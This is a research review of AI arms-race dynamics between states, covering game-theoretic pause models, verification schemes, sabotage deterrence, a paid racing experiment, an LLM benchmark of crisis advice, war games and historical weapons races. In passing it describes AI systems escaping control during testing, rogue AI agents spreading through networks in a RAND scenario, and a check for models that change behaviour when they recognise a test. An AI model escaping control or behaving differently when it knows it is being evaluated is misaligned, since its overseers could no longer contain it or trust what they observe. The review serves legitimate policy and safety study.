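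According to Roussel and colleagues, RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, combines both games in one model. It compares national strategies, taking into account the returns countries earn on the way to AGI, their beliefs about the costs, and when they expect AGI to arrive. Katzke and Futerman's case concerns the final prize, but these earlier returns matter because a government that gets economic and military benefits from each new generation of AI has a reason to keep going even if it doubts that it will finish first. Another RAND study, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), models American and Chinese choices as a series of interactions in which each side can react to the other.

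### How bad a disaster has to be

Roussel and colleagues calculate when a country's own interests would lead it to pause. In their model, two countries each choose either to pause, which removes the risk of disaster from their own system, or to race, which leaves a 15 percent risk. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner's system escapes control, both countries get −C. C can be much larger than anything a country could win, whereas earlier models treated a disaster as no worse than total defeat.

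Each country's chance of winning also depends on the capability gap, Δ, which is how far the frontrunner leads, and on technological uncertainty, σ, which reduces the effect of that lead. If both countries choose the same policy, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A country that races against one that pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ).

Take two equal countries, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each wins half the time and gets 0.5 on average. If A races while B pauses, A's odds rise from 1 to about 4.5, which is an 82 percent chance of winning. Its expected payoff is then 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). Pausing is at least as good when this is no more than 0.5, which means that C must be at least 1.6. The formulas give A these payoffs for three values of C:

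| Outcome | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A races, B pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| A pauses, B races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

The three columns differ only in C, the harm that a disaster would do. The first is a prisoner's dilemma, since A does better by racing whatever B does. The second, where C = 3, is a trust dilemma, since A should pause if B pauses and race if B races. In the third, where C = 10, A should pause even if B races.

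When one country is ahead, a fourth outcome becomes possible, in which the laggard races alone. With the same W and σ, the formulas give these ranges of C:

| Frontrunner's lead (Δ) | Both race | Trust dilemma | Laggard races alone | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

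In the last row, the laggard has only a 12 percent chance of winning if both pause. Racing alone raises that to 38 percent, so the laggard is tempted to race unless C is above 3.6. The frontrunner is likely to win anyway and would rather not add to the risk. With these numbers, the forced race persists at higher values of C when one country has a small lead than when the two are exactly even, although Roussel and colleagues associate it with rivals who are nearly level.

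A smaller winner's advantage (W) makes restraint easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, equal countries can move from a forced race to a trust dilemma once C reaches about 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling σ has a similar effect. If Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, or if spies can quickly close a gap, W is lower than supporters of racing assume.

The 15 percent is a judgement by Roussel and colleagues, who place it between median forecasts of about 5 percent for human extinction and surveys in which researchers gave higher figures for a wider range of bad outcomes. If racing carried a 5 percent risk instead, C would have to reach 2.9 before equal countries could trust each other to pause. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, citing open letters, opinion polls and the new AI safety institutes. This evidence shows that people are worried,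 but it does not measure C or show that leaders would give up a lead.

The pause in this model is also a joint decision to take full precautions before going ahead, rather than a permanent ban, because one of the two countries always wins even when both pause. Each country chooses once and acts as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real policy comes out of domestic politics, where an American president faces an election every four years.

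### Why an agreement can run out of time

Even two countries that want to pause need some way to check on each other. Inspections have to reveal enough to catch a cheat without revealing so much that they endanger the country being inspected. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this difficulty is the main reason arms control is rare. In *The Manhattan Trap*, which draws on their work, Katzke and Futerman expect it to defeat most attempts at arms control for AI. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, because racing to build it is so dangerous that states might accept imperfect inspections.

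Brundage suggests that inspectors ask a country to account for how it has used its chips. A chip can do only so many calculations per second, so inspectors could look for "dark compute" that the country could not explain. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for instance by using distinct hardware. This distinction would help less against a secret attempt to build superintelligence, which need not look military.

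*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines how long such an agreement could last. In its main example, a leader and a follower six months behind agree to pause capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances while the other keeps to the pause, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6.

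The agreement depends on the response window, which is the time a country has to discover cheating and restart its own programme before it loses its position. A follower that starts cheating on the first day of the pause needs 12 months to catch the halted leader, twice its original lag, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as it gets closer. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later goes faster. The window shrinks to 8.6 months if cheating starts 12 months into the pause, and to 5.7 months if it starts after 24, even though the leader's lead is unchanged.

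Cheating is worth 3.2 if it works and 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and restarts. Complying is worth 2.5, so a 32 percent chance of timely discovery is enough to make cheating worth less on average than complying. At that low a chance, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three, and a government that wanted to be reasonably sure of catching its rival would need far more monitoring.

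As the window shrinks, inspectors have to find violations faster to keep the chance of discovery at 32 percent, and faster detection costs more. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation. At a window of 6.9 months, the necessary monitoring uses up that entire gain. The example reaches this point after 18.9 months, and Gan shows how other conditions change the date:

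| Condition | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months, not six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

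Cheaper monitoring adds almost 13 months, after which the scheduled end of the pause would come before a cheat could catch up. Cheaper monitoring matters even more between close rivals. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement can begin at the original price, but one can at half that price. Gan developed the test with Plan A in mind, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a five-year pause between the United States and China. That pause would be longer than any agreement in the table.

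The dates are only illustrative. Gan says that no evidence guides the values for national survival and strategic control, and the results change drastically with the danger of racing. The main example assumes a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. When Gan uses the 80 percent that the model of AI development produces, resuming the race would be so dangerous that a threat to do so is not believable at first, and cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. When the danger is much lower, the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement ends almost immediately.

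Real agreements may be harder to sustain than the model suggests, because its monitoring cost covers resources but not the secrets inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle. On the other hand, Gan counts being overtaken as a decisive loss, although in the simulation a leader that ignored the cheating for the full 36 months would still reach the final milestone first. Even when an agreement can hold, both countries may race, because racing remains the best reply to a rival that races.

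Gan also estimates that a 12-month pause by the leader alone, without an agreement, lowers the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent, while a joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27 percent. The main benefit of an agreement is that the leader can pause for longer without being overtaken. A 24-month joint pause lowers the chance to 7 percent, but only if the first country to finish can also end the danger from the other's programme. If the follower carries on until it finishes too, the chance is 79 percent.

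Some domestic rules could backfire. A cap on the monthly risk from the leader's own programme lowers the chance that this programme causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent if there is no foreign rival. But if a rival is racing, the same cap raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, because it slows the leader late in development, when AI is most dangerous, and lets a rival with weaker precautions catch up.

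### Restraint and hidden progress

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, examines whether competitors can restrain each other without a treaty. It models two firms, though the economists think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a steady speed, and a disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of that research. In the cooperative pattern, equally capable firms advance only as fast as safety research does. If one falls behind, it races to catch up, while the leader may wait.

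Both firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high enough, restraint replaces racing as the equilibrium. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain but does not guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh found that if the danger rises steadily as capabilities outrun safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as AI development can.

In another version of the model, each firm can keep new capabilities hidden for a fixed time before deploying them. A longer delay gives a firm that cheats more time to build a lead before its rival can respond, so restraint becomes harder to sustain. The model assumes that hidden systems bring neither profit nor danger until they are deployed. A real system could escape during internal testing, which would make secrecy more dangerous than it is in the model.

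An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies competitors who cannot restart once they stop. A delay in seeing that a rival has stopped also raises the risk of ruin in this model, because each firm keeps going in the hope of outlasting the other. Both results favour openness, but in Armstrong's model public knowledge of capabilities could make racers less careful. The results differ because Armstrong's teams have no mutual restraint to maintain, whereas two countries trying to hold back each need to see what the other is doing.

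### Deterring a rival by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence that does not depend on trust. They call it mutually assured AI malfunction, after mutually assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed. They argue that a state would have good reason to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, because it would suffer if the rival either succeeded or lost control of its AI system. The sabotage could start covertly, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that proponents of the idea present physical attacks as a last resort.

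Unlike a race, this kind of deterrence would slow both sides down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt it could stop AI permanently, because better algorithms and chips would eventually make dangerous systems easier to build. At best it would delay those systems, and the value of the delay would depend on whether states used it to do safety research or reach an agreement.

A threat of sabotage works only if the state making it can recognise a rival's bid for dominance, which is difficult because AI progress is hard to see from outside. The state might attack a commercial project on suspicion, or wait for proof and act too late. Brundage would tie threats to published safety standards, so that everyone knew what would trigger a response. But rivals would first have to agree on those standards, which would make sabotage much less appealing.

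The threat of sabotage also deters a state only if the sabotage is likely to succeed. Karl Mueller lists ways for a state to protect its AI programme from attack, such as hardening its facilities, hiding them and making them quicker to repair. States have good reason to do this, if only to guard against theft, but better security weakens deterrence because it leaves them with less to fear from sabotage. Mueller's alternative is for a state to reassure its rivals, for example by sharing technology, so that they have less reason to attack.

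Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry most about escalation. Both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, so a threat of physical attack may be hard to believe. Rendall and colleagues think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. The United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage. So the threat would be most believable when the stakes were highest and leaders had the least time to think.

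A war could also start without a deliberate decision to destroy a rival's programme. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race would raise the stakes in any crisis over the island. A secret cyberattack might weaken a country's forces without its knowledge, and both sides could then enter a confrontation expecting to win. Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is less likely than a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. He argues that AGI would not make a first strike reliable, but accepts that the temptation to try one could add to this fear.

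### Whether a faster race would be steadier

In the collection of papers, Sarah Kreps argues that crises escalate mostly when rivals misread each other, citing the confrontations over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. She therefore wants to shorten the uncertain years before AGI. Once AGI arrived, governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions might play out and how a rival might interpret them. Even partly similar forecasts would give the two sides a basis for negotiation.

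Her argument requires some openness as well as speed. She assumes governments can see how well rival systems perform and how much computing power went into them, even if the designs stay secret. She also puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, so speeding up could remove many years of uncertainty. Brundage, writing in the same collection in 2025, expected AI to do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. On his timetable, speeding up would remove very little uncertainty and would mostly take time away from safety work.

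Less uncertainty can also intensify a race. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, countries are more inclined to race when they are confident about what it takes to build superintelligence, because extra speed is then more likely to decide who wins. Kreps is describing uncertainty about a rival's intentions, which can turn a crisis into a war, and clearer information may well help with that. But she concedes that openness is also a prisoner's dilemma, since a country that reveals its progress while its rival hides may end up at a disadvantage. Her fast, open race would therefore need much of the trust that a joint pause requires.

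## Experiments and war games

Formal models show what would follow if competitors copied each other, feared falling behind or broke their promises, but not whether people actually do these things. To study this, researchers have paid volunteers to race against each other, given AI models decisions that a government might face, and asked experts to act out an AI crisis.

### Pairs of people in a race

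In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people play a game for real money, based on a race much like the ones in Han's earlier simulations. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants, and 340 finished. Each player ran an imaginary company and faced one anonymous competitor.

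In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe move took a player one step forward, and an unsafe move took them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Players earned far fewer points from each round: one each if both were safe, two each if both were unsafe, and, if only one was unsafe, 2.4 for that player and 0.6 for the other.

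Only the winner risked a setback, which meant losing everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. In the 60 percent group, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

A race lasts nine rounds on average. The table shows a player's expected points in a race of that length, and the last column shows how often people made unsafe moves from the second round onwards.

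| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe move against an always-safe rival | Unsafe moves observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

At the two higher risk levels, both players do much better if both stay safe. But against a rival who always stays safe, a single unsafe move wins the whole prize and adds very little risk. This explains why players are still tempted to make an unsafe move even when making one every time would almost certainly end in disaster.

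Fernández Domingos and Han registered their two main hypotheses before collecting any data, so that they couldn't choose hypotheses to fit the results. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no difference. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they played unsafe, but it didn't. The 10 percent group played unsafe somewhat more often than the other two, by a margin that was only just statistically significant, but the researchers added that group after seeing how the first players behaved.

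A further exploratory analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Its findings deserve less confidence, because anyone who tries enough comparisons will find something by chance. The clearest pattern was that players tended to follow a rival's unsafe move with one of their own. In the two fullest versions of the analysis, the coefficients for the rival's last move were 0.640 and 0.607. The first gives an odds ratio of about 1.9. This means that for a player who had just played safe and was in an average position, an unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds of playing unsafe next. If that player would otherwise have played unsafe half the time, the rival's move would raise that to about 65 percent.

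The size of this effect depends on the method. In the preregistered type of regression, which gives each pair its own baseline level of recklessness, the odds ratio is only 1.3 and falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). This may be partly because two players who provoke each other for several rounds end up with a high shared baseline, which hides some of the copying.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect of race position is significant in only one of the two full versions (p = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other). In that version, each step of lead is associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe move, but only when both players have just played safe. For a player who has just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated odds rise slightly with a larger lead. Fernández Domingos and Han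 caution that none of these associations establishes cause and effect.

This game was very different from a contest between states. A reckless winner hurt nobody else, whereas an AI catastrophe could ruin the loser and everyone outside the race. The effect of that difference is unclear, because formal models disagree about whether a shared danger makes racers more careful. The players were members of the public, over two-fifths of them from South Africa, competing for £2 with no way to negotiate, whereas a government has advisers and can talk to its rival. The experiment gives some support to the idea that recklessness spreads by imitation, which the security dilemma depends on, but it doesn't show how strongly states would imitate each other.

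### AI models as advisers

An official deciding whether to match a rival's weapons programme might well ask an AI model. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 decisions of this general kind. The researchers started from a catalogue of more than 1,600 AI risks compiled at MIT and used GPT-5.1 to select the risks that involve several actors, write a scenario for each and discard the poor scenarios.

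In one scenario, a prisoner's dilemma, an AI model plays the defence minister of a mid-sized state negotiating with its main rival over autonomous strike drones. If both countries accept verifiable limits, they keep rough parity and reduce the chance of accidental escalation. If only one accelerates, it gains a decisive edge in the air. If both accelerate, they enter an expensive and dangerous arms race. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits.

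Each model played both sides of every scenario, with no communication between them, and succeeded when the result gave the two sides the highest combined payoff. The models succeeded 61 percent of the time. The table shows the results for five of them in three kinds of game. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve, and a crash is the worst result for both.

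| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 87% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 77% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a minister who cares only about their own country does better by accelerating. The benchmark counts that choice as a failure because it adds up both sides' interests, so the models' low scores there are not exactly mistakes. Their results in the trust dilemma are more worrying, because mutual restraint is the best outcome for each side separately and the models still reached it only 57 percent of the time. If Katzke and Futerman are right that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, several of these models would advise a government to race when it had good reason to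 hold back.

The wording of the question also affects what models choose. When Cobben and colleagues added explicit numerical payoffs to the stories, the rate of socially best results in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. When they removed the story and left only the numbers, the models made the self-interested choice in about 91 percent of prisoner's dilemmas. An analyst who presents a crisis to a model as a payoff table may therefore get more aggressive advice than one who describes the same crisis in words.

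Two governments might also rely on different models. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, scores were six points lower on average, and the most cooperative models accounted for most of the drop. A country advised by Claude Opus 4.5 could often be the only one holding back if the other was advised by Grok 4.1 Fast.

Adding a trusted mediator, who privately recommends an action to each side, raised the success rate of six models from 62 to about 93 percent. Binding contracts raised it by only three percentage points overall. In Chicken, models told that the other side would swerve often drove straight on, and crashes rose from 6 to 38 percent. The mediator result probably would not carry over fully to world politics, because the models were told that the mediator was trustworthy, while the main difficulty in practice is finding one whom both Washington and Beijing trust.

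The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Each model also had to make a single decision on its own, whereas an official using one could ask follow-up questions or ignore its answer. However, the models seem to have taken the scenarios at face value. Cobben and colleagues used another model to read the reasoning of ten of them, and it found signs that they had recognised a test and changed their behaviour in only 0.34 percent of cases. Because the models differ so much, a government that wants such advice should at least ask more than one and describe the problem in more than one way.

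### Intelligence Rising

In war games, people play governments and companies and react to each other for hours. The best-documented one on the AI race is Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

A typical game had eight to twelve players in four teams. Two teams played the United States and China, and two played technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covered two years. In each turn, a team could make two policy moves, anything from a treaty to a blockade, and decided which AI research to fund. It could keep its moves or its research secret. All the teams committed to their choices before a facilitator worked out the results, often by rolling dice. Each team had its own victory conditions, and some outcomes counted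 as a loss for everybody.

The players came from universities, think tanks, student groups, training courses, insurers and AI companies. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, many of whose members worry about AI risk. In at least ten games, more than half the players worked in AI development or AI governance. Most sessions were in Europe or North America, so mainly Westerners played the Chinese leaders.

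No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI, roughly equivalent to AGI, because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many players knew the arguments about AI risk well. Company teams often spent earlier turns lecturing governments on safety while putting most of their own research into capabilities.

The teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly, and when they did, at least one of them usually broke the agreement in secret. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying. The facilitators say this made them much more worried about war. They came to think that a settlement would need to guarantee the survival of both democratic and non-democratic governments, since a state that expects to be permanently dominated has little to lose by attacking.

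Theft was among the most common events, as teams broke into each other's systems to take model weights or research secrets. Players who had neglected security often discovered near the end that they had lost their lead. A government that relies on a lead to give it time for safety work could therefore lose that lead when it is too late to change its plans.

Government teams generally reacted to the last problem instead of preparing for the next one. Some were still debating misinformation while companies were automating large parts of the economy. A change of party in the White House could also undo a strategy or an agreement, especially when Republicans replaced Democrats.

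Some games went better. Coordination between the state teams helped, and so did pausing before anyone reached AGI, which gave players time to check that their systems were safe. Together with the refusal to delay at the end, this suggests that it's easier to stop before AGI is within reach than after. That would matter a lot for a government that plans to race first and slow down later, as Aschenbrenner recommends.

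However, the designers built some of these results into the rules. They arranged for companies to race ahead unless governments acted early, and they set AI progress to be faster than they expected at the time. In some games, after the teams signed a treaty, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply or try to cheat. A real government might never discuss cheating so directly, or its own officials might leak the plan. Players also know that the game will end by the evening, so a team that delays gives up its only chance to see what its AI does, whereas a real state would still exist the next year.

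The way the lessons were collected is another difficulty. The three facilitators whose reflections Gruetzemacher and colleagues report also designed the game and helped write the paper. They filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games and otherwise relied mainly on memory, along with reports they had written for some clients. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these limitations, which make phrases such as "usually" and "in quite a few games" hard to interpret. The finding that nobody delayed is less vulnerable to these problems, because a single exception would have been memorable.

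### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND, an American research organisation, runs much shorter games about the day after an AI crisis begins. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with players including policymakers, researchers and people from industry. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

Each exercise lasts two hours, and the players don't need to prepare. Ten to sixteen people, whom RAND selects for their careers and knowledge, usually play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. RAND's researchers write a two-turn scenario in advance, and the players recommend a response at each turn. Unlike in Intelligence Rising, nobody plays China, so the players react only to events that RAND has chosen.

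*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario about an AI race. The scenario opens with intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has approved a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks for direct government support.

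The players' advice depended largely on what they thought AGI would do for whoever had it first. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted an aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Those who feared falling behind China more than they feared AI itself wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Players who worried more about the danger to humanity would have accepted a smaller lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

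The players could not settle the question by looking at evidence. Predd and colleagues report that the players wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage, and whether the company's claim and the Chinese timetable were believable. In a crisis, officials would thus be trying to resolve, with little time, the dispute over decisive strategic advantage that divides Fearon from the supporters of racing. Intelligence about the rival's programme would be of limited help if officials still disagreed about what winning the race would mean.

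Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report on four runs of a war game about a different crisis. The players first face an enormous cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in game time, they learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents, spreading through computer networks worldwide for reasons nobody understands.

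Players who blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI wanted very different responses, some of which were incompatible. A wrong guess in the first week could therefore lead to retaliation against an innocent state. The formal models leave out this path to war because they treat loss of control and conflict between states as separate dangers. Smith and colleagues also found that players had no plan for identifying and shutting down infected systems, and many thought responding would be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far.

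Other exercises produced similar lists of missing tools. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes better monitoring of how AI capabilities spread and earlier warning of biological threats. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, helped host a full-day exercise in spring 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to start preparing now for the hardest cases, although it calls its findings preliminary.

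### Finding gaps and estimating probabilities

A single war game can find a gap in a plan. If experienced players need to shut down infected systems and none of them knows who has the authority or the means, someone can check whether a plan exists. This works even if the game is unrealistic in some respects, such as making a cyberattack seem far more likely than it is.

Some of the reported gaps may not be real. RAND's players have two hours and no preparation, so they may not know about a plan that a department already has. Games also tend to reveal the gaps their designers already had in mind. RAND wrote a scenario about rogue AI agents, and the players asked for ways to deal with them. A government that relied on such exercises would want other people to write some of the scenarios.

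War games are a poor source of probabilities, because how often an event happens in a game depends on the designers' choices. Rogue AI agents attacked in all four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario only because RAND had put them there. Players have more freedom in Intelligence Rising, but its 43 games are far from a random sample of possible futures. The same few people designed and ran them, the players came largely from the same circles, and nobody knows whether a president would act as a graduate student does when playing the role. Even if all 43 games had reached deployment without a delay, that would not show that the chance of a delay is below about 7 percent, as it would for a random sample at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

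Running more games wouldn't solve this. A thousand games under the same rules would only give a very precise estimate of what happens in Intelligence Rising. The problem is clearest when dice decide the outcome. Gruetzemacher and colleagues often used a roll to determine whether the final AI was safe, so the share of games that ended in catastrophe partly reflects the odds they had set.

The people who run these games mostly claim less for them. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox described the first version of Intelligence Rising, which they hoped would shed light on plausible futures, identify critical decisions and expose gaps in research. Smith and colleagues likewise recommend games for problems where the important factors and the links between them are still unclear.

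Games would be more like experiments if their designers randomly assigned groups to versions that differed in only one detail. RAND could run Two Moonshots with many groups and tell a random half that China would probably catch up within months of an American success. If those groups were much less eager to race than the rest, that would be good evidence that the belief in a lasting advantage drives players' advice to race. In the existing runs, players brought their own beliefs, and those who expected a lasting advantage may have differed from the others in many ways, including how much they already distrusted China.

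## What earlier weapons races did to safety

Governments have raced for new weapons before, so historians can examine what leaders did when they feared a rival. The well-documented cases are few, and some are famous because they went badly, so they can show how racing damages safety but not how often.

### A German bomb that nobody was building

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Many of the scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb were refugees who feared that Hitler would get one first. The Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission* describes the United States and Germany as apparently level in 1940. The Americans pulled ahead from about 1941, partly because a German physicist wrongly ruled out graphite for reactors. American scientists had agreed to keep their results secret, so the Germans could not discover the mistake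 by reading journals.

The Americans did not know they were ahead of Germany. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the plutonium research in Chicago, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. He had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that its scientists knew as much as his own. At about that time, Germany decided that a bomb would take too much effort and kept its work at the research stage, while the United States moved to full production.

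By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic programme was making no real progress. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while some evidence remained unexplained. In November 1944, an Allied mission found strong evidence in Strasbourg that the Germans had never got beyond research and development. According to the Department of Energy, the last fears of a German bomb ended only in April 1945, when the Allies captured most of Germany's uranium. Germany surrendered in May, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August.

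Groves faced a real difficulty, because it is hard to prove that a secret programme does not exist. But the project had also acquired other purposes. Arjun Makhijani found that officials had apparently rejected Germany as the first target as early as May 1943, without telling the scientists. In *Rotblat Account*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat recalls Groves saying in March 1944 that the real aim was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally.

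Rotblat left in December 1944, once it was clear that Germany had no bomb. Security officers forbade him to tell his colleagues why. He says that most of the scientists who had joined mainly out of fear of Germany but stayed on wanted to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared that leaving would hurt their careers. None of these motives depended on a rival, so learning that Germany had given up could not stop the work.

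### The missile gap

The United States made a similar mistake about the Soviet Union in the late 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to America, and launched the first satellite. American analysts then had to guess how many missiles would follow. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* gives these figures for Soviet ICBMs:

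| Estimate | Missiles |
|---|---|
| Air Force in late 1957, for 1960 | 500 |
| CIA in late 1957, for 1960 | 100 |
| CIA in early 1960, for the end of that year | 36 |
| Actually deployed by the end of 1960 | 2 |

In *Of myths and missiles*, Dwayne Day puts the true number at four, which hardly changes the comparison. The CIA's first forecast was about 50 times too high, and the Air Force's was about 250 times too high. British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence and produced more accurate estimates, so the Americans' assumptions were partly to blame. The Air Force also stood to gain from high estimates, since it would operate most of the missiles the United States built in response.

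In the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), an official argued that the agency's estimates had contributed to the crisis but had not caused it. He attributed the crisis to the impression that Soviet advances in rocketry had made on politicians, the public and the estimators themselves. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Day rejects the popular story that officials didn't tell him about doubts that the gap existed.

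Better evidence came from U-2 spy planes and Corona satellites, and a CIA retrospective (1975) dates the end of the information gap to late 1961. By then two administrations had struggled to respond to a Soviet lead that did not exist, according to the agency's *What was the Missile Gap?* Kennedy had accelerated the American missile programmes, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs even though the estimate had been corrected. The build-up probably also added to Soviet fears, and many historians think Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for his country's real inferiority.

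### Plutonium in a hurry

Soviet leaders knew in 1945 that the United States had the atomic bomb, because it had just used two. They built a plutonium plant called Mayak in the southern Urals, largely with the labor of soldiers and prisoners. In *Where Radiobiology Began in Russia* (2010), Mira Kosenko, a physician who treated people exposed to radiation from Mayak, describes the effects of the rush there.

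The first reactor started in June 1948, and within a day pieces of uranium fuel had stuck to the graphite around them. When this happened again a month later, the administrators would not let the plant shut the reactor down. By January 1949 its aluminium pipes had corroded so badly that it could no longer run. The project's leaders wanted to save the uranium, so workers took the highly radioactive reactor apart and sorted 39,000 pieces of fuel by hand. All the men at the site took part, including thousands of prisoners. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, inspected fuel himself, and a colleague thought he could have died if he had stayed until the end.

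Fuel removed from the reactor was supposed to cool for more than 20 days before other workers extracted the plutonium. Managers sometimes shortened the cooling period to get the plutonium sooner, which exposed those workers to more radiation. *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010* puts the average external dose at about 200 milligrays a year or more until 1953. Mayak's own limit was 15 roentgens, or roughly 150 milligrays, so the average dose exceeded it.

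The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, but its treatment of waste became more dangerous afterwards. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009) reports that the Mayak plutonium plant released radioactive waste into the Techa River from 1949 to 1956, nearly all of it in the two years from December 1949. About 28,000 people lived in villages along the river. The authorities moved some 7,500 of them between 1953 and 1961, after they had received most of their radiation dose.

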